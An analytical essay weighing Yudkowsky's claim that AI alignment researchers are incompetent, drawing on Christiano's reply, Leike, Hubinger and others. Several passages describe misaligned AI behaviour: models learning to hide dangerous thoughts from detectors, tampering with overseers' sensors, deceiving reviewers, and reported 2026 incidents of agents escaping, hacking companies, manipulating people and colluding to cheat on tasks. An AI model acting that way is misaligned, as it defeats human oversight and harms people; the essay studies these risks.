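He may have removed the passage only to give new readers a better introduction, without meaning to retract it. But the shorter version is easier to assess, because readers can examine what Yudkowsky says about the field without first deciding whether he is uniquely gifted.

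In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they repeat the charge that the field hasn't shown it can tell good plans from bad ones. They also warn against assuming that AI companies secretly know what they are doing. Their example is banks, which employ security experts but still demand hard-to-remember passwords full of symbols, years after the man who wrote the American guidelines apologised for recommending such passwords. They infer that a company that looks incompetent at something outside its main business often is.

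Their main explanation, however, is that the field is young. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare alignment researchers to alchemists in the year 1100. If the alchemists had offered half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, none would have worked, however clever the alchemists were. This is a criticism of what the researchers know, and they could still be very able.

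Yudkowsky kept this emphasis in August 2026, when he debated Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at AI companies and at the British government's AI Security Institute. According to gustaf's *Transcript: Yudkowsky & Irving debate scalable oversight* (2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligent AI was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions" or of anything much like them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

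### Unsolved, unproductive or incompetent

Readers can easily slide between three claims that Yudkowsky makes or implies about the field, but each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is unsolved | Nobody can show that any method would work on AI far more capable than people | |
| The field is unproductive | Its results bring a solution little closer, given the people and money it uses | The problem is still unsolved. So is cancer, although its researchers have made progress |
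| Its members lack competence | Other able people would do better at the same task | Results are few. The task may be too hard for anyone, or employers may want something else |

Yudkowsky's claim that the problems are "in fact out of reach" makes the charge of incompetence harder to prove, because the harder alignment is, the less he can infer about researchers from their failure to solve it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competent field would have a 5% chance of a breakthrough within ten years and an incompetent one 1%. Ten years without a breakthrough would then favour incompetence by only 99 to 95. If the problem were easier, so that the chances were 60% and 10%, the same failure would favour incompetence by more than two to one.

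His case for the two stronger claims therefore has to rest on something else. It can be put as four premises:

1. **Incentives.** Researchers get money and publications for appearing to succeed, so most of them choose problems on which they can.
2. **Recognition.** The field can't reliably tell real progress from apparent progress.
3. **The critic's judgment.** Yudkowsky can tell the difference, and he sees almost no real progress.
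4. **Silence.** Nobody else wrote down the difficulties unprompted or produced a plan that survives his objections, so hardly anyone else has the necessary ability.

The premises about incentives and recognition could be true even if Yudkowsky were a poor judge of research, but by themselves they show only that nobody knows how much progress the field is making. He needs the premise about his own judgment to conclude that it is making almost none, and the premise about silence to conclude that other researchers aren't his peers.

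### Incentives

Outsiders can check much of the premise about incentives without taking a view on alignment. They can find out who funds the research, how employers choose whom to hire, and whether anyone suffers for publishing a safety method that later fails. Even Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people drift towards the most tractable problems.

Researchers at AI companies have a further incentive, because their employers need models that behave well enough to sell. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) describes a dispute over whether their work does any good. Critics say that it speeds up the companies, which can't release a model until it behaves acceptably, and that the methods probably won't work on superintelligence. Defenders answer that researchers are learning things that may carry over, and that the methods should at least make the next generation or two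 of models safe enough to help with the research. Halberstadt thinks that people who care about the danger should take these jobs, because otherwise equally talented people who don't care will take them.

As with the Bank of Japan, bad incentives alone don't show that anyone is mistaken. Yudkowsky also says that the field selects for people willing to work in it even though its real problems are out of reach, a claim that only someone who already accepts his view of the problem will accept. A fairer test would compare researchers who have long-term funding and no need to publish with those who must renew a grant every year. If he is right about incentives, the first group should choose noticeably harder problems.

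### Recognising progress

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, thinks researchers can now measure progress in many areas. In *Alignment is not solved* he lists several, including "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. Researchers score this by the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovers. For example, if the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% after learning from correct answers, the gap is 20 points. If the strong model gets 75% after learning from the supervisor's flawed answers, it has recovered 15 of those points, or three quarters of the gap.

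This score distinguishes better methods from worse ones, so Yudkowsky's claim is false if he means that the field can't recognise progress on anything. But researchers can calculate the score only where they already have the correct answers. He is concerned with systems whose work people can't check, and which might behave well until they are powerful enough not to have to. Whether success on today's tests counts as real progress depends on how well it carries over to such systems, which he and his opponents dispute.

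Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a measurement is of little use to people who don't know which readings are dangerous. Their example is the *Titan*, a submersible that took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its owner, OceanGate, fitted sensors to monitor the hull. After passengers heard a loud bang in July 2022, the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency, and in June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard. The example supports their point, but OceanGate's critics had warned it years earlier and could draw on mature engineering knowledge. Alignment has no such knowledge, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves insist, so the field's critics can't claim the same authority.

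The field's members disagree so much that at least some of them must be badly wrong, and this is better evidence that the field lacks a recognition function. Halberstadt's two sides can't agree on whether a large part of current work is good or bad for the world. In *What just happened?*, a critic who still hopes the field can learn from its mistakes writes that "alignment research" no longer has a widely shared definition under which it is robustly good. Shah guesses that he and Yudkowsky would also disagree sharply about how useful a typical set of alignment papers is to newcomers.

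If funders are poor at recognizing good research, much of their spending would be wasted, though not necessarily all of it. Suppose that 5% of proposed projects would make real progress, and that funders approve 60% of these and 30% of the others. Only about one in ten approved projects would then be good, so most of a billion dollars would buy noise. But if each project cost a million dollars, the money would also buy about 95 good projects. The noise would cancel that benefit only if it stopped people from ever finding the good results. That is a stronger claim, and Yudkowsky gives no separate evidence for it.

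### Christiano's reply

Two weeks after Yudkowsky posted the list, Christiano replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which contains 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He agrees that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, and that relatively few researchers are working effectively on the technical problems that matter most. He also accepts that no current plan is very likely to work without a lot of revision, and that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they won't be forced to solve it in time.

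They disagree mainly about how much anyone can know about what further research would achieve. Christiano thinks that Yudkowsky has no special expertise in how research makes progress, and that his confident remarks on the subject aren't grounded in the history of science, knowledge of how successful disciplines work or experience of research. He cites Yudkowsky's lost bet on the Higgs boson and his prediction that a small group would build advanced AI. These are only two cases, and neither involved judging a research proposal. Christiano's stronger point is that he knows of no evidence, such as technical projects or good day-to-day predictions, that Yudkowsky's intuitions are reliable.

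Christiano also denies that MIRI's failures show how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an AI that would let people shut it down without trying to bring the shutdown about, and he takes this as evidence that such an AI is close to unworkable. Christiano replies that society has put very little effort into the problem, and that MIRI would probably make no significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. If a group would solve nine in ten solvable problems of some kind, its failure on a problem multiplies by ten the odds that the problem is unsolvable, compared with about 1.1 if the group would solve only one in ten.

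There is some tension in Yudkowsky's position, because he treats MIRI's failure as evidence that the problem is hard and other researchers' failure as evidence that they are incompetent. He could answer that MIRI attempted the hard problem and the others avoided it. That is a reasonable answer for researchers who did avoid it, but he would have to show project by project that they did.

Christiano's most useful objection is that a flaw in one version of an approach doesn't show that the whole approach is hopeless. To show that, a critic must argue that future researchers won't find any version that works. Christiano observes that Yudkowsky readily assumes a future AI will find some way around people's safeguards, but gives future researchers much less credit for finding ways around their difficulties.

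Christiano's example is interpretability, the work of understanding what is happening inside an AI system. Yudkowsky argues that if developers train an AI against a detector of dangerous thoughts, they will partly teach it to have dangerous thoughts that are harder to detect. Christiano regards this as an objection to only one use of the tools, since developers could keep the detector out of training and use it only to inspect the finished system. Yudkowsky's list already includes a reply: discovering a dangerous plan inside one AI doesn't tell anyone how to build a safe one, and a less careful company may go ahead anyway. So Yudkowsky had thought further about interpretability than Christiano's example suggests. But he dismisses it in a few sentences, and Christiano says that Yudkowsky is mostly ignorant of the current state of that research.

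Christiano also complains that the list doesn't engage with the most serious proposals for solving alignment. One of his hopes is that AI systems will greatly speed up alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous. People would then have to check the systems' ideas, and he thinks checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every kind of research. He grants that the list may not have been meant to answer such proposals, but he thinks the omission matters if Yudkowsky wants to estimate the chance of disaster or complain that nobody else writes similar lists.

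Yudkowsky and Soares partly addressed this omission in the supplement to their book, where they discuss the plan to have AI solve the problem. They argue that people couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones, especially if the AI proposing them was capable of deception. So the central question is again whether people can recognize a correct solution. Christiano's rule about checking works well for a mathematical proof or a faster computer program, where errors eventually show up. It is less reassuring for a safety method whose failure would kill everyone before anyone could report it.

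Christiano isn't a neutral judge, because his own research belongs to the field that Yudkowsky dismissed. But he offered to make competing predictions on any questions Yudkowsky chose, which could settle part of the dispute. He argued that if the past 20 years had supported Yudkowsky's intuitions, they should help Yudkowsky predict something better than people who don't share them. The two already had their Olympiad bet, but it concerned how fast AI would improve, and they needed bets on what research would achieve.

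A researcher who had debated Yudkowsky supported Christiano in the comments. He found Yudkowsky's intuitions valuable but too abstract to justify so much confidence, because a real solution would probably depend on details those intuitions leave out. Another commenter had privately written a list of his disagreements before reading Christiano's, and found that the two largely matched. This is modest evidence that people didn't raise these objections only out of deference to Christiano, though people with similar training may make similar mistakes.

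### What other people's silence shows

The peer test is a circular way to decide who may dispute the list, because someone who thinks Yudkowsky chose the wrong difficulties would never have written that list. The test also treats inventing an idea and recognising its importance as the same ability, although many physicists who couldn't have invented quantum mechanics did valuable work once they had learned it.

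Other researchers had also written more about the difficulties of alignment than Yudkowsky suggests. Christiano points to a report on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, which his Alignment Research Center published about six months before Yudkowsky's list. He counts at least ten difficulties in the report that are as serious as the twenty or so technical ones in the list, and says about half of them are different from Yudkowsky's. One is that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, in ways they couldn't recognise however long they looked. Christiano regards the list as mainly a piece of teaching or persuasion, so he thinks other researchers had no strong reason to prioritise writing one.

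Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, answered the list with five more difficulties, which he said were off the top of his head. One was that nobody could verify a model's safety without access to the process that trained it, even with excellent tools for looking inside the model. Yudkowsky urged him to keep going and turn them into a post, but added that he had been trying to list more central problems. Hubinger had shown that he could find new difficulties, but only after someone prompted him, and Yudkowsky still judged which ones were central.

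Yudkowsky asked a commenter who had kept his disagreements private, "Why privately?!" The commenter, a graduate student in mathematics who was moving into alignment, explained that turning his notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of work, that he feared for his reputation as a newcomer, and that he expected somebody better known to write a better reply. He had also been angry. He had already found the objections, and his reasons for not publishing them had nothing to do with his ability. Other readers said that when a community's leader keeps calling people's ideas worthless, people stop offering them, though some replied that the same bluntness had persuaded them to take the danger seriously.

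So silence is weak evidence about ability. The absence of a convincing plan is better evidence, because companies and researchers who had one would have strong reasons to publish it. But it is much stronger evidence that the problem is unsolved than that nobody competent is working on it.

### Other people who reached a similar verdict

Someone who thinks alignment is solvable can still be scathing about the field. In 2023 one writer, who had assumed that plenty of people were working on the problem, looked more closely and concluded that nobody was on track to solve it. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning in general. OpenAI had about 400 employees, of whom about seven were on the team responsible for aligning superhuman systems.

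He then criticized each of the main lines of research. He compared trying to understand the inside of AI models to doing basic particle physics two hours before somebody starts a nuclear reactor. He thought training on human ratings worked well for existing models but would fail once people could no longer judge the results. In his view, the best available plan was to improve such methods step by step with the help of AI, and he found it embarrassing that there was nothing better.

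His verdict only partly supports Yudkowsky's. He thought that excellent machine-learning researchers could solve the problem through experiments, that the field's failure so far was almost no evidence of how hard the problem was, and that the chance of an AI catastrophe within 20 years was about 5%. He was also very sceptical of MIRI's abstract research. A reader replied that he seemed at least as confused about the real difficulties as the average researcher he was criticising.

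People in a field can agree that most of its work is useless while disagreeing completely about which work is useful. Suppose a field has five equally large schools, and each thinks the other four are wasting their time. Everyone in it will agree that 80% of the research is worthless. An outsider can conclude that the field has trouble judging its own work, but can't tell from this which school is right, or whether any of them is.

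### From missing experts to mistaken ones

When Yudkowsky began working on alignment, he could say that hardly anyone had studied it. In 2013 he still described the problem roughly this way, saying at the start of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* that civilization didn't seem to be handling AI. The claim that expertise is missing is comparatively easy to support, and Lewis would accept it where few people have looked at a question.

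By 2022 AI safety was an established field, and Yudkowsky was saying that most of its members were mistaken about what counted as progress. He therefore needed to answer Lewis's question, "How are you better?" Part of his answer was that he had noticed the lethal difficulties without anyone else having to persuade him. This is good evidence that he recognized the problem early, but it has become less relevant to who understands the problem best now, because of the work others have done since.

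The comparison with alchemy can be read as a return to the easier claim. If nobody yet understands how to align a superintelligence, then the people in the field aren't experts on that question, and outsiders needn't defer to them about it. This is the most defensible form of the verdict, but if the field is at the stage of alchemy, so are its critics. A sensible person in 1100 might have doubted every alchemist because none could explain why his plan should work, but would have had no good way to estimate how much more knowledge the task required. The comparison therefore gives reason to distrust every confident plan, as well as confident predictions that the problem is out of reach.

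### Who the experts are

No single group is clearly the right one to ask. Researchers at AI companies know the current systems best but have an interest in continuing to build them. Academic specialists in machine learning are more independent, but many have never worked on alignment. MIRI's staff have thought about superintelligence the longest, but they have their own past positions to defend. Lewis's approach would be to look for points on which these groups agree despite their different interests.

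They largely agree that the problem is unsolved. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub 2025), Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, thinks that most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Leike, also at Anthropic, titled his piece *Alignment is not solved*. Christiano has since joined OpenAI's board. He told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of AI taking over within the next year looked closer to 10% than 1%, and Patel reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Such admissions carry more weight from people whose employers or organisations would benefit from good news.

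There is no similar agreement that the task is hopeless or the field incompetent. Irving strongly disagreed with Yudkowsky about how hard alignment is, but told 80,000 Hours that AI developers should slow down "now." *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's argument that it is more than 98% likely. People can therefore share much of Yudkowsky's alarm without agreeing that the field is incompetent.

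Outside assessments mostly concern companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, grades AI developers on safety. According to EA Crux Project's *Alignment Progress*, no company in the institute's Winter 2025 index scored above C+ overall or above D on existential safety. The low grades support Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody has an adequate plan. They are much weaker evidence of whether the researchers are competent, since a company can employ excellent researchers and overrule them or give them too little time.

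*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed AI safety researchers about the field's mistakes, and their answers included "not enough independent thought". The interviewer warned that the sample might not be representative and that it included nobody from MIRI or with similar views, because none of the MIRI staff he approached was available. In *Prosaic AI alignment*, Morgan S (2026) writes that Christiano's approach of studying systems like today's became more or less the field's standard way of thinking, even though people forgot the original arguments for it.

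If so, researchers' errors are probably correlated, and someone reasonably accurate who takes a different approach has a reason to keep giving their own view some weight. The correlation doesn't justify giving that view nearly all the weight.

A better survey would ask about the three claims separately. It could ask researchers from several schools how likely existing methods are to work on superintelligence, which results of the past five years brought a solution closer, and which researchers outside their own school do good work. Their answers to the last two questions would show how much they agree about progress, which neither Yudkowsky nor his critics have measured.

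### What recent results show

The field has made current models behave better. According to Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, including how closely they follow their developers' written rules. The same post warns that this improvement isn't keeping up with the higher stakes of greater capability, and that researchers still haven't fully solved problems such as getting models to resist deliberate attempts to make them misbehave.

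A field can therefore make real progress while the danger grows. Suppose the rate of serious misbehaviour per task halves every year while the number of tasks people give AI systems triples. The number of serious incidents would then rise by half each year. If the later tasks also gave the systems more power, each incident could do more harm.

The failures of 2026 were serious. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. In July the agents started hacking other companies, and in a similar incident an Anthropic system manipulated people. Groups of agents had coordinated to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier description of AI, in the supplement to their book, still fits. They wrote that AI seems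 helpful in the typical case, with "a regular stream of spectacular mishaps".

These incidents show that existing methods had not made AI agents reliable. They are weaker evidence that the field is unproductive, because we don't know how the same agents would have behaved without its work, and because companies decide how much access to give an agent and how closely to watch it. They also don't show that the researchers are incompetent. Hubinger and Leike had written that alignment remained unsolved, so failures of this general kind did not surprise them.

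The good results don't refute Yudkowsky, since he predicted in 2022 that many of the worst problems wouldn't appear until AI became dangerously capable. An AI that behaves well today is roughly what both he and his opponents would expect. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how much it matters that current systems mostly seem nice.

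Leike expects developers to learn from each generation of models. "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models," he told Transformer, for *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Yudkowsky fears that there isn't enough time for this. If Leike is right, most safeguards should keep working with modest changes when a model becomes much more capable, and researchers should catch the failures while they are still small. On Yudkowsky's view, several safeguards that had worked well should fail at once, in ways that earlier tests didn't reveal. Before each new model, researchers could write down which safeguards they expect to hold and invite Yudkowsky to do the same. A few generations of such predictions would test how well both the field and Yudkowsky recognise progress.
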